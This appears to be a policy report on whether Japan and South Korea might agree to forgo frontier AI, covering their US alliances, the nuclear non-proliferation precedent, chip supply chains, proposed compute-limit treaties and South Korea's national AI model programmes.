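# Japan and South Korea: alliance dependence, AI ambitions and the prospect of forgoing frontier AI

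## Two US allies with chip industries and ambitions in AI

Japan and South Korea are treaty allies of the United States. Both rely on American forces for part of their defence, and on the threat of American nuclear retaliation to deter a nuclear attack. Both also have industries that AI developers elsewhere cannot easily do without. South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory chips that feed data to AI processors, and Japanese companies make many of the chemicals, wafers and machines that chip factories use. Both governments are funding large AI models of their own, partly to depend less on American ones.

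That mix makes them a useful test case for proposed agreements under which most states would forgo frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the training runs that produce them. Some people have proposed such agreements because they fear these systems could cause a catastrophe. A state forgoes frontier AI if it agrees not to develop it despite having the means, or being able to acquire them. Would Japan and South Korea accept such a limit in return for American protection and other benefits, and on what terms?

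As of early December 2026, no such offer to either country is publicly known, so we can't study how they responded. We can look at their present conduct on AI and at their much longer record on nuclear weapons and missiles, where the United States did press them to accept limits. To interpret that record, we need some idea of what the two countries get from Washington and what they have that Washington needs.

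### What the treaties oblige

The original US–Japan treaty was lopsided. Under the *Security Treaty Between Japan and the United States of America* (1951), Japan, which had no armed forces after its defeat in the Second World War, gave the United States the right to keep troops "in and about Japan". It also promised not to grant bases to any other power without American consent. In exchange, the United States agreed only that its forces "may be utilized" to protect Japan from attack, which left the decision to Washington.

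The replacement treaty, reproduced in United States Forces, Japan's *Treaty of Mutual Cooperation and Security* (1960), is firmer. In Article V each party recognises that an armed attack on either of them "in the territories under the administration of Japan" would endanger its own peace and safety, and declares that it would act to meet the danger in accordance with its constitution. Japan has no such obligation if the United States is attacked elsewhere. Japan's main contribution, under Article VI, is to let American forces use bases in Japan for the security of the country and the wider Far East. Since 1970 either government has been able to end the treaty with one year's notice.

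South Korea's treaty came out of the Korean War of 1950 to 1953, which stopped with an armistice and never formally ended. The two governments signed the treaty in October 1953, and it took effect in November 1954. It uses nearly the same formula as Japan's, but covers an attack in the Pacific area on territory that either party administers, so on paper South Korea also has obligations towards the United States. It too allows either side to leave at a year's notice.

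Neither treaty mentions nuclear weapons, sets troop numbers or defines what it means to "act". The allies therefore rely heavily on deployments, war plans and statements that an American president can change. The United States has about 55,000 active-duty troops in Japan, according to *U.S.-Japan Relations* (2026), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress. Roughly half are in Okinawa, the southern island chain closest to Taiwan. The United States has about 28,500 troops in South Korea, mostly ground forces, according to the service's *South Korea* (2026).

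North Korea is the clearest threat that Japan and South Korea share. It has nuclear weapons and missiles that can reach both countries, and its artillery can hit Seoul. Russia matters largely because it has a new partnership with North Korea and may be passing it advanced military technology.

The two allies differ in their approach to China. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said in November 2025 that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, and Japan's relations with China have since been at their worst in over a decade. China responded with measures that included a ban on exports to Japan of critical minerals and other goods with military uses. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, has been trying to repair relations with China, his country's largest trading partner, and has said that South Korea should not become too deeply involved in a conflict over Taiwan.

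The US alliances with Japan and South Korea remain separate. At Camp David in August 2023, the leaders of the three countries made a "commitment to consult" one another about regional threats. Chatham House, a British research institute, points out that this falls short of a military alliance. The United States would probably have to persuade each government separately to join an American arrangement on AI.

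### Extended deterrence, abandonment and entrapment

Extended deterrence is a promise to defend an ally, with nuclear weapons if necessary, so that others do not attack it. The United States has aimed to cover over 30 allies and partners in this way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Extended Deterrence and Regional Nuclear Capabilities* (2026). The promise is hard to make believable because a president who kept it might expose American cities to retaliation. North Korea is developing missiles that can reach the United States, and may already have them. Only a war would test the promise, so allies judge it by indirect signs such as troop numbers, joint exercises and official language.

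Political scientists call the two resulting fears abandonment and entrapment. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, analysed them as a single problem and credited the terms to Michael Mandelbaum. Abandonment happens when an ally leaves the alliance or withholds its support. Entrapment happens when an ally drags a state into a conflict in which it has little or no interest of its own. Reducing one risk tends to increase the other. A state that backs its ally loyally is less likely to lose it but more likely to end up in its wars, and keeping its distance has the opposite effect.

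Peh, Park and Paik (2026) argue in *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* that weak allies can fear both abandonment and entrapment, because they can neither control the stronger state nor easily replace it. The usual view is that weak allies worry about abandonment and strong ones about entrapment. In the late 1950s, however, Japan feared that the American bases on its soil would draw it into a war with the Soviet Union or China. South Korea today has both fears about a war over Taiwan. American troops might leave the peninsula to fight in it, exposing the South to an attack from the North, or South Korean forces might have to join in.

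Peh and colleagues also studied South Korea's behaviour in three crises between the United States and North Korea, in 1993–94, 2002–05 and 2017–18. On their account, South Korea argued its case inside the alliance, sought support from other countries and offered the North incentives to negotiate, without simply following Washington or breaking with it. This is some reason to expect that South Korea would bargain, rather than simply agree or refuse, if Washington asked for a limit on AI.

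US policy in 2026 has given South Korea more reason to fear abandonment. The US National Defense Strategy did not explicitly mention extended deterrence, and it called on South Korea to take "primary responsibility" for its own defence. In August President Trump told the Pentagon to "substantially reduce" joint exercises with South Korea hours before they were due to begin. Pitas, Lawder and Kim (2026), in *Trump orders Pentagon to cut back military exercises with South Korea*, report that he complained of the cost and of Seoul's refusal to take part in actions against Iran. He had not discussed the decision with Seoul beforehand. Within days the two militaries were shortening the drills and scaling back field training, according to Lee and Kim (2026), in *US, South Korea to cut length, scope of military drills*.

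Japan's troubles have been more about money. According to unnamed sources in Japan Today's *U.S. demands Japan triple troop-hosting costs to ¥3 tril over 5 years*, American negotiators want Japan to pay more than 3 trillion yen over five years towards hosting US troops, about three times the current sum. Tokyo is considering about half of what the US wants.

There is evidence on the other side too. American officials told Japan in February 2026 that the US commitment to its defence still included nuclear weapons, according to UNITED24 Media's *US Bolsters Nuclear Umbrella for Japan to Counter Regional Threats*. Congress has also made it harder to withdraw troops from South Korea. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-South Korea Alliance* (2026) describes a provision in the current defence act that blocks funds for cutting troop numbers there below 28,500 until 60 days after the defence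 secretary has met conditions that include certifying that the cut serves US interests and that the allies have been consulted. In July the House of Representatives passed next year's defence bill by 216 votes to 212, again with limits on funding a reduction, according to *美하원, 국방비 1700조원 승인…주한미군 감축엔 제동* (임, 2026) in the Seoul newspaper Segye Ilbo.

These provisions delay a president's troop cuts but do not prevent them. Presidents have made large cuts before. Nixon withdrew about 20,000 troops in 1971, and George W. Bush ordered 12,000 out in 2004. Carter planned to withdraw some 15,000 more in the late 1970s but gave up because of opposition, much of it from Congress.

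Fear of abandonment could push an ally either way on AI. A government that worries about losing American protection might accept a limit to keep Washington friendly, or it might refuse on the grounds that a country which could find itself alone should not give up a powerful technology. Both reactions appear in the nuclear history.

### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member agrees not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts international inspection of its nuclear material. In return, it keeps the right to civil nuclear technology, and the five undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. A member can withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.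 South Korea signed in 1968 but did not ratify until 1975, and Japan signed in 1970 but did not ratify until 1976.

American allies also struck a bargain with the United States alongside the treaty. *Friendly Proliferation* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes it as extended deterrence, meaning US nuclear protection, in exchange for an explicit commitment to renounce nuclear ambitions. *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, likewise treats the guarantees as crucial in dissuading allies from starting weapons programmes during the Cold War. This bargain is the closest precedent for forgoing frontier AI, because capable states gave up a technology while a stronger state offered them a substitute.

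The bargain is under some strain, even in the United States. CSIS interviewed 42 American experts on whether Washington should permit or help certain allies to acquire nuclear weapons. Half were opposed, but 19 thought opinion had become more favourable to the idea over the past five or ten years. Nuclear weapons specialists were the most hostile, while experts on grand strategy and particular regions were more open.

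### Who makes what in AI

Building a frontier model takes a long chain of suppliers. One company designs an AI processor, and a chip factory makes it on a disc of silicon, using light-sensitive chemicals and extremely complex machines. Other plants make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply the processor with data at high speed, and a packaging plant joins the two. Tens or hundreds of thousands of these processors then go into data centres, where AI companies use them to train models and run them for customers. The table gives rough positions along this chain. The shares are rounded estimates for 2025, and some are changing quickly.

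| Stage | Leader | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of AI processors | Nvidia (US), over 80% of sales | Weak: a few start-ups | Weak: a few small designers |
| Contract manufacture of chips | TSMC (Taiwan), about 70% | Samsung, about 7% | Very small; state-backed Rapidus aims at mass production of advanced chips in 2027 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix (South Korea), over half | SK hynix and Samsung together, about 80% | No Japanese supplier; the US firm Micron makes memory in Hiroshima |
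| Chipmaking equipment | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines; large US firms in other tools | Mostly imports | Roughly 30% of world sales; about 90% of the machines that coat and develop wafers |
| Materials | Japan | Imports much of what it needs | About half of silicon wafers; about 90% of the most advanced photoresists (light-sensitive coatings) |
| AI data centres | United States, about three-quarters of known AI supercomputing capacity | A small share | A small share |
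| Frontier models | US companies, then Chinese ones | Behind the leaders | Behind the leaders |

Both countries are strong in chips, near the start of the AI supply chain, and weak in models, at the end of it, where a limit on frontier AI would apply. Neither leads in models now, so each would be giving up the chance to lead, along with whatever independence its own models might bring.

The effect of a limit on their companies would depend heavily on which countries it covered. If Japan and South Korea stopped frontier training and American companies carried on, SK hynix and Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of chip equipment, would lose few sales, because most of the demand comes from data centres elsewhere. A worldwide slowdown would hurt sales more, particularly for South Korea, whose memory makers now earn so much from the AI boom. A limit on the two countries alone might well cost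 them less than a worldwide one, even though it looks less fair.

Japan and South Korea's place in the chip supply chain also gives them bargaining power. Takaichi speaks of Japan's "strategic indispensability", meaning that Japanese technology should be made essential to supply chains around the world. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan used this kind of leverage against South Korea by tightening controls on exports of three chemicals used to make chips and displays. It did not fully lift the restrictions until 2023. Using the same leverage against the United States would be much riskier for either country, because both depend on it for defence. American export controls already restrict what their chip companies can do in China.

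The United States is currently asking its allies to invest more in AI. Japan has promised to fund $550 billion of projects in strategic American industries, including semiconductors and AI, and South Korea has pledged $350 billion, including $150 billion for shipbuilding. The Camp David agreements provided for joint work on AI research and standards. An offer of protection in exchange for restraint in AI would be a sharp change in policy for both the United States and its allies.

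### Where the two countries might part ways

If an offer did come, Japan and South Korea might well respond differently, partly because of China. Both would presumably want strong evidence that China was bound by a similar limit and was keeping to it, but South Korea has more trade to lose from any arrangement that Beijing saw as directed against China.

Domestic politics could matter as much. The Liberal Democratic Party has governed Japan almost without a break since 1955, so the politicians who signed an agreement might still be in office to carry it out. South Korean presidents serve a single five-year term, so a commitment on AI would have to survive a change of government. The two main South Korean parties both support the alliance, and the gap between them has narrowed, but they have long disagreed about how closely to follow Washington and how to treat China and North Korea.

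Japan and South Korea differ most in their nuclear records. Japan has American consent for its plants to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel, the two processes that can yield material for weapons. South Korea began a weapons programme in the 1970s, dropped it under American pressure, and has spent much of the time since asking for the same rights as Japan. Lee has used American demands on his country to win Trump's support for enrichment, reprocessing and nuclear-powered submarines, although talks on the details have run late. This suggests that Seoul would probably use a request for restraint in AI to ask for other things as well.

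## What agreeing to forgo frontier AI would mean

A state that forgoes frontier AI promises other states that neither it nor anyone under its jurisdiction will train a model above an agreed limit. If it could never have built such a model, it gives nothing up. Without the promise, other states could not rely on its restraint.

Neither Japan nor South Korea hosts a frontier developer today. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses the lack of a frontier developer to define an "AI middle power", a jurisdiction that cannot regulate models where companies create them but can still influence how companies deploy them. A country can meet this definition without having promised to forgo frontier AI.

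Japan and South Korea may not be able to reach the frontier even if they try. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) put the cost of training GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, at about $41 million. A run ten thousand times larger, which Belfield thought possible by 2030, would need cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Either country could easily pay for another GPT-4, but the larger sum would strain both. What they would give up therefore depends on how high the limit is set, because a low limit could stop work they are paying for now, while a very high one would rule out only something they may never do anyway.

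### Not spending, delaying and asking permission

A government that drops its model project to save money has not forgone frontier AI in this sense, because it can reverse the decision in the next budget and the country's companies can keep developing their own models in the meantime.

Delay is harder to distinguish, because most people who want a limit expect it to end some day. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specifies when the whole treaty would lapse. Most cover how a single state can leave. For AI, Finke recommends limiting training compute for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limit. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances at four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took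 to construct.

A reasonable way to distinguish forgoing frontier AI from delaying it is whether the state can regain its freedom just by waiting. If the limit expires on a known date, the state has only delayed, and companies can spend the time preparing for that date, as Finke warns. If the limit lasts until other states agree that conditions are right, the state has forgone something, even if the limit eventually ends.

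Belfield suggests that regulators might eventually have to approve each frontier training run in advance, as they do with rocket launches. A company that could expect approval from its own government would give up very little, but if foreign officials made the decision and usually refused, the effect would be close to a ban.

### What the limit covers and whom it binds

Most proposals limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify a ceiling. One sets it at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷, a thousand times the lowest.

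By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or fragment of a word in the training text). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is six times the lowest ceiling but less than a hundredth of the highest. A country could train such a model without being anywhere near the frontier, so a country that agreed to the lowest ceiling would forgo a good deal more than frontier AI.

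*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the lowest ceiling. It is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. They want to prevent superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at every cognitive task, until developers can build it safely. They would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

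A cap on training compute is an imperfect way to limit AI ability because training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run just under a fixed cap could in four years produce a model as capable as one that takes about 80 times as much compute today. They would therefore also restrict research, including work on better training methods, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to make AI-relevant chips or their components.

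For Japan and South Korea, the research restrictions could easily cost more than the training limit. SK hynix and Samsung compete by developing faster memory, and Japanese suppliers compete by improving the materials and machines used to make each new generation of chips. On a plain reading of the draft, much of that work would need international monitoring, and some of it might become illegal.

A promise that covered only government laboratories would restrict little, since companies do most of the training. Scher and colleagues propose that each state stop any entity within its jurisdiction from doing such training. Foreign subsidiaries are harder to cover. If a South Korean company trained a model through a subsidiary in California, American law would stop it only if the United States had accepted the limit too. Otherwise South Korea would need a law that applied to its companies' activities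 abroad. MIRI has argued for something similar in an essay on states outside its proposed agreement. People and firms would have a duty not to assist banned research, wherever they go. A worthwhile promise would have to cover at least the foreign companies that Japanese and South Korean firms control.

### What the written proposals ask of an ally

The mildest proposal is *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024). Member states would regulate frontier AI at home to a common safety standard, share its benefits widely, and keep advanced chips and cloud computing from states that refused to join. They could still build frontier models. Japan and South Korea would be among the core members because of their place in the chip supply chain. They might well be net contributors, since O'Keefe wants much of the benefit to go to poorer countries. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss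 of frontier chips and software.

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement works similarly and is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country unless an international agency had found that country compliant with agreed safeguards. Only a handful of producing countries, including Japan and South Korea, would need to take part, and this agreement too would leave them free to build AI.

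Belfield also proposes a joint frontier project between the United States, its allies and leading companies, and again lists both countries as likely members. Allies would contribute money, chips and expertise. The computing clusters would be in the United States, guarded by its security agencies, and Washington would probably make the decisions after notifying or consulting the others. Allied users would use the finished models through an API, a connection to a model that stays on the provider's computers. Alternatively, licensed organisations in each country could hold copies of the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

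If the project went well, it would later absorb national model developers. Belfield would do this without a ban, by giving the project priority, and perhaps exclusive, access to the newest chips. Developers who stayed outside could train smaller models or adapt the project's. An ally that agreed to this allocation would in effect forgo its own frontier model in return for a share in an American one.

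The MIRI draft would require far more, and would apply to the United States and China too. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. States would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities open to inspection. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Sixteen H100s can perform 10²² operations in about a week, so a well-equipped South Korean university laboratory could need a Chinese official's approval to train a model.

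In return, members could keep running existing models and keep making and owning AI chips under supervision, while outsiders could not buy the chips. At first only the United States and China would sit on the governing council, each with a veto, and they could amend the agreement between themselves. Other members could make recommendations, and the council might admit states with particular leverage over AI. Even sales of AI chipmaking equipment between members would need the council's consent, so China could block Tokyo Electron from selling such a machine to Samsung.

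Leaving would be very hard because a state would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, surrender or disable its large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. For South Korea, that would presumably include the main factories of Samsung and SK hynix. As a last resort, members could also use force against a state that seemed to be building superintelligence. In MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the United States and China negotiate first and other countries join later, so Tokyo and Seoul might see the terms only after those two had settled them. Such an agreement does not look close. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still wrote, in the version published in July 2026, that the political will for it did not exist.

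### When only the allies stop

Allies could forgo frontier AI in a tiered arrangement, where the United States keeps developing it, or in a general halt, where the United States stops too. Belfield's joint project in its later stages comes close to a tiered arrangement, and the MIRI draft is a general halt. *Chips for Peace* is neither, because every member may keep building. Axios' *First look* (2026) also describes a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China, in which companies in several countries would continue at a slower pace, perhaps for a decade or so. An ally might try to get one of its own companies included in that plan.

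An ally has different reasons for accepting a tiered arrangement than for joining a general halt. If American companies are still developing frontier AI as fast as they can, Japan does little to make the world safer by stopping. The United States might still want Japan to stop, perhaps to keep scarce chips and engineers for its own project or to reduce the number of places from which a dangerous model could leak. But Japan would then be doing the United States a favour and would expect something in return.

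The ally's bargaining position would also weaken over time. American models would improve, the ally's engineers would move to other work, and restarting frontier development would become harder each year. The United States would have less and less reason to fear that the ally might change its mind. The ally therefore has good reason to ask for much of its compensation early, or in a form that Washington cannot take back.

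In a general halt, an ally would not fall further behind the United States, and a government that took the danger seriously might join for that reason alone. A less worried government would be tempted to stay out while others gave up frontier AI, since their restraint would make it safer whether or not it joined. This is why MIRI relies so heavily on denying chips to countries that stay out.

Tokyo would probably find a Chinese veto harder to accept than American leadership. Seoul might worry more that a general halt would hurt memory chip sales. Both governments may therefore prefer a tiered arrangement with generous compensation over a general halt, even though the arrangement would leave them more dependent on Washington.

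### What an ally could get in return

The simplest thing Washington could offer in return is money, which O'Keefe includes among the possible benefits. Its main advantage is that Washington can't take it back once it has paid. But Japan and South Korea are rich, so Washington might more realistically offer to reduce the investments they have pledged in the United States, or ask Japan to pay less towards the cost of American troops.

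Access to models could take several forms. O'Keefe mentions subsidised use, help adapting models to local needs, and dedicated computing capacity for running them. API access is easy to provide but also easy to cut off. A copy of the weights on Japanese or South Korean soil would keep working after a quarrel, although it would gradually fall behind newer models.

O'Keefe warns against benefits that would let a state abandon the agreement and keep chips or weights. Yet a nervous ally would want something close to that, because assets it could keep would protect it if Washington broke its side of the agreement. It's hard to see a complete solution, but the two sides might compromise on older models, or on weights held in a facility that both guard.

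Security is the most obvious thing the United States has offered allies in the past. It could promise to keep troops in place, make firmer nuclear commitments, or share AI-based defences against cyberattack. But both countries already have defence treaties with it. If Washington began to present protection as a reward for restraint in AI, they might reasonably wonder whether it would withdraw that protection in a dispute over AI.

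Japan and South Korea's dependence on the United States also weakens their bargaining position. Belfield points out that allies could threaten to withhold chips and talent from an American project and to build a joint one without the United States. But Belfield doubts that East Asian allies could provide for their own defence if Washington withdrew its support in response, or that Britain or France would replace that support.

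A role in decisions could mean anything from a briefing to a veto. Belfield expects consultation, which would require Washington to give up little. A much stronger version would use what Belfield calls multiparty control, in which chips start a frontier training run only after every party has approved it cryptographically. Belfield discusses this mainly as a way to stop the misuse of diverted chips, but in a joint project it could let Tokyo or Seoul block American training runs. Washington would probably resist it for that reason, and the hardware still needs development.

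### Hard cases

Agreeing to forgo frontier AI means promising not to train a model above the limit or commission someone else to train one. Some borderline cases are easier to settle under this definition than others.

Japan and South Korea have large manufacturing industries, so models that control robots are an obvious product for them. A model that can only direct a robot to weld car bodies or sort parcels is not general-purpose and falls outside the definition. Scher and colleagues would permit robotics research for specific tasks, and could allow exceptions to the compute ceiling for uses such as self-driving vehicles. But a robot that can follow any spoken instruction in an unfamiliar building needs broad knowledge and the ability to plan. A company could train a general-purpose model for such a robot and call it a robot controller. An agreement would therefore have to judge the model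 by what it can do and how much compute went into it, whatever product the company intends to sell.

A South Korean company might instead download a foreign model with freely available weights and train it further. Light adaptation for Korean law or medicine would not be frontier development. Heavy further training could be, if the original model was already strong, and a rule that counted only the company's own compute might miss it. If the rule also counted the compute used to train the original model, even a trivial adjustment could break the limit. Scher and colleagues address this with a separate ceiling of 10²³ operations for further training. That seems sensible, although someone would have to keep lowering the ceiling as methods improved.

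Renting computers abroad is a clearer case. If a Japanese company orders a training run above the limit in a data centre in Texas or Malaysia and keeps the resulting model, Japan has not meaningfully forgone frontier AI. The promise therefore has to apply to whoever commissions the run, wherever the computers are. Under a general halt, the host country would also have to stop the run if it had joined.

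SK hynix could supply memory for someone else's training run without breaking the promise, because it would neither direct the run nor control the model. In a tiered arrangement, Washington would want those sales to continue. Under the MIRI draft, SK hynix could still make memory for permitted uses, but inspectors would track AI chips from the memory factory onwards, and the council could cap how many of those chips are made each year.

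The last case is a Japanese investor with a stake in an American laboratory, as SoftBank has in OpenAI. A shareholder with no control over training is not developing frontier AI, so a tiered arrangement could allow the stake. The stake would become a problem if it gave the investor the power to order training runs, or a right to the weights of a model it had paid the laboratory to train. A general halt of the kind Scher and colleagues propose would be stricter, since it would forbid members to fund banned research anywhere. In a tiered arrangement, such stakes might partly compensate Japan for its restraint by giving Japanese shareholders some of the profits from American AI, but they would not guarantee that the Japanese government could use the models.

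## The national AI model projects of South Korea and Japan

Japan and South Korea both want sovereign AI, meaning AI that a state can build, run and change without another state's permission. The term covers at least three aims, and how much each country would give up under a limit on frontier AI depends on which of these it has for its own models.

A government may want a national model about as capable as the best American and Chinese ones. It may want a domestic fallback good enough to keep ministries, banks and hospitals working if foreign models became unavailable. Or it may want to lead in a niche, such as AI for factory robots, where its companies already have skills and data that foreign developers lack.

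A limit on frontier AI would, almost by definition, prevent Japan and South Korea from matching the frontier. It would probably still allow a fallback model, which only has to be adequate, and a copy of an American model's weights stored in either country could partly serve the same purpose. The effect on specializing in a niche such as robotics is harder to predict, because a robot's software may depend on a large general-purpose model that exceeds the limit.

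South Korea is spending public money on all three aims at once. Japan has put its largest sum into robots.

### South Korea's contest for a national model

South Korea's science ministry launched a project in June 2025 to develop foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. The ministry chose five teams, gave them access to GPUs (graphics processing units, the usual processors for AI) and planned to eliminate teams in stages until two remained. The target was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, as Nam (2026) reports in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*.

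The target changes over time because the ministry compares the Korean models with foreign ones from the previous six months, according to 이 (2026), in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*. It is also vague, since a model with 95% of the leader's score on exam questions may still fail at the long, difficult tasks that customers would pay most for.

The teams also had to train their models "from scratch". They could borrow published designs but not start from the weights of somebody else's model. In January 2026 the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud, part of the company behind South Korea's largest search engine, for breaking this rule. Naver's model processed images with a component whose weights came from Qwen, a family of models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Naver Cloud's overall score had been high enough to advance. The ministry also dropped a team led by NC AI, then changed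 its rules to add the start-up Motif Technologies.

South Korea's from-scratch rule mainly protects its ability to keep building new models without foreign help. Building on Qwen would produce a capable model sooner and for less money, and that model could still serve as a fallback, because nobody can take back weights that a company has already downloaded. Under a long limit, South Korea would gradually lose the ability to build models on its own, as well as giving up whichever model it had in progress.

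### How far behind the Korean models are

Four teams entered the next evaluation, in August 2026. The ministry awarded up to 40 points for benchmark tests, 35 for expert assessments and 25 for user evaluations, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026). Of the 40 benchmark points, 25 depended on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score, and the other 15 on tests by a state agency.

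Artificial Analysis, which runs the index, replaces some of the tests from time to time. Scores from different versions aren't comparable, so comparing a Korean score from August with an American one from a later month can mislead. The four Korean scores, however, come from a single evaluation, and one of them also has a world ranking, which is enough to set a lower bound on the gap.

| Team | Model | Index score | Share of the leader's score | Result |
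|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 47 | Unknown (tenth in the world) | Eliminated |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | At most 79% | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | At most 74% | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | At most 66% | Advanced |

Motif 3 ranked tenth with a score of 47, the highest of any model from outside the United States and China, so no Japanese model can have scored above 47. The world leader must have scored at least 47, and the maximum percentages in the table are based on that figure. The real percentages are presumably lower. All three teams still in the contest scored below 40, short of even 95% of Motif's score, which would be about 45.

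Motif filed an objection to its elimination. Lee (2026) reports in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* that the company complained that its 16-point lead over LG on the index had shrunk to about four points in the ministry's marking. The lead would shrink this much if the ministry multiplied each index score by 25/100, which would give Motif 11.75 points and LG 7.75. The same formula would give a model that scored 65 fewer than 17 points out of 25, so it compresses differences between any models in this range.

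The other parts of the evaluation could easily outweigh four points. The gap between the best and worst teams was 2.4 points in the experts' scores and 5 in the users' scores. The ministry, which dismissed the objection in September, said Motif did worse on usability.

Some people suspected that a team had tuned its model to the tests. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis about this, and it found no sign of systematic memorisation, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*. Motif's score was therefore probably fair, at least for the abilities that the index tests. The ministry had good reasons to care about usability, but by giving weight to it, the ministry dropped the team that had come closest to the project's stated target. Its scoring was better suited to finding a usable fallback than to trying to match the frontier.

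### The separate frontier programme

By the August evaluation, the ministry already doubted that the project was big enough. Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, had prompted the rethink. In *독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진"* (이, 2026), Ryu describes consultations that ran until mid-June, in which companies and experts agreed that competition had moved to a different level. A US order on access to American models added to the pressure that June.

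The result was a second programme, due to start in March 2027. According to Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, the state planned to invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion), with 3.9 trillion for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion for training data. The state would take a stake in the venture so that the public could share in any profits, and participating companies would have to match the state's investment.

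The hardware budget comes to roughly $285,000 per GPU, which presumably also covers servers, networking and other equipment. The data budget would buy about a trillion tokens of high-quality material, according to *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (서, 2026). Large models now train on tens of trillions of tokens, so this would supplement the data that companies have already collected.

Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon argued that South Korea needs its own frontier model to avoid becoming subordinate to other nations, according to The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026). He has also cited cyberattacks as a reason for the programme and warned that the gap between countries with frontier AI and those without could become much wider. In October he told lawmakers that South Korea must secure frontier AI as a national strategic asset, as 이 (2026) reports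 in *종일 프런티어AI 공방…배경훈 "국가적인 전략자산 차원, 반드시 확보"*.

These are reasons to want a secure supply of very capable AI, and an American guarantee could in principle address some of them. But it would do little to ease the worry about subordination, since South Korea would be relying on the United States for AI as well as defence.

The ministry's technical goal is more modest than Bae's language suggests. Ryu said it was unrealistic to aim to match America's best-funded companies. He thought that with about 5 trillion won from the state and a similar amount from private investors, South Korea might get close to the leading Chinese open models, whose weights anyone can download. Ryu also wants to replace the 95% target with something more concrete.

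Investors may contribute more than that. At a parliamentary audit in October, the opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha described a programme with 5 trillion won of public money and 11 trillion of private money, or about $12 billion in all (서 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*). Belfield estimated the cost of the very largest future runs at hundreds of billions, so even the bigger figure would leave South Korea well short of the American leaders.

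On these figures, South Korea would be giving up a serious attempt to become a strong follower. A model close to the best Chinese ones could be a very good fallback, and it might help Seoul get better terms when buying access to American models. But a follower has less to lose from a limit than a leader does, and South Korea might get much of the same benefit by downloading the Chinese models, if it were willing to trust them.

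Parliament approved the money on 2 December 2026. The ministry's AI budget is 9.4 trillion won, about 85% more than in 2026, and includes 4.6 trillion for GPUs, data and talent to develop a top-tier model, according to 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*. Lawmakers also created the investment fund meant to pay for the frontier programme, but cut its planned spending from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion. Tax revenue from the chip boom helped the government raise total spending by 13.3%, as 박 (2026) reports in *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*. A worldwide halt to frontier AI would therefore hurt the budget as well as the chipmakers.

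Much of the programme is still unsettled. The ministry planned to invite applications as soon as the budget passed and to choose companies in February 2027 at the earliest. It had not decided whether to set up a special company to build the model. A government that wanted to trade the programme away could do so more easily now than after private investors had put in trillions of won.

### Does South Korea need two programmes?

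The older project continues alongside the new one. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage each have about 1,000 Nvidia B200 GPUs for the current round, and the ministry will choose two of the three companies in February. Other companies will also be able to apply for the frontier money, according to *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI* (Jie, 2026).

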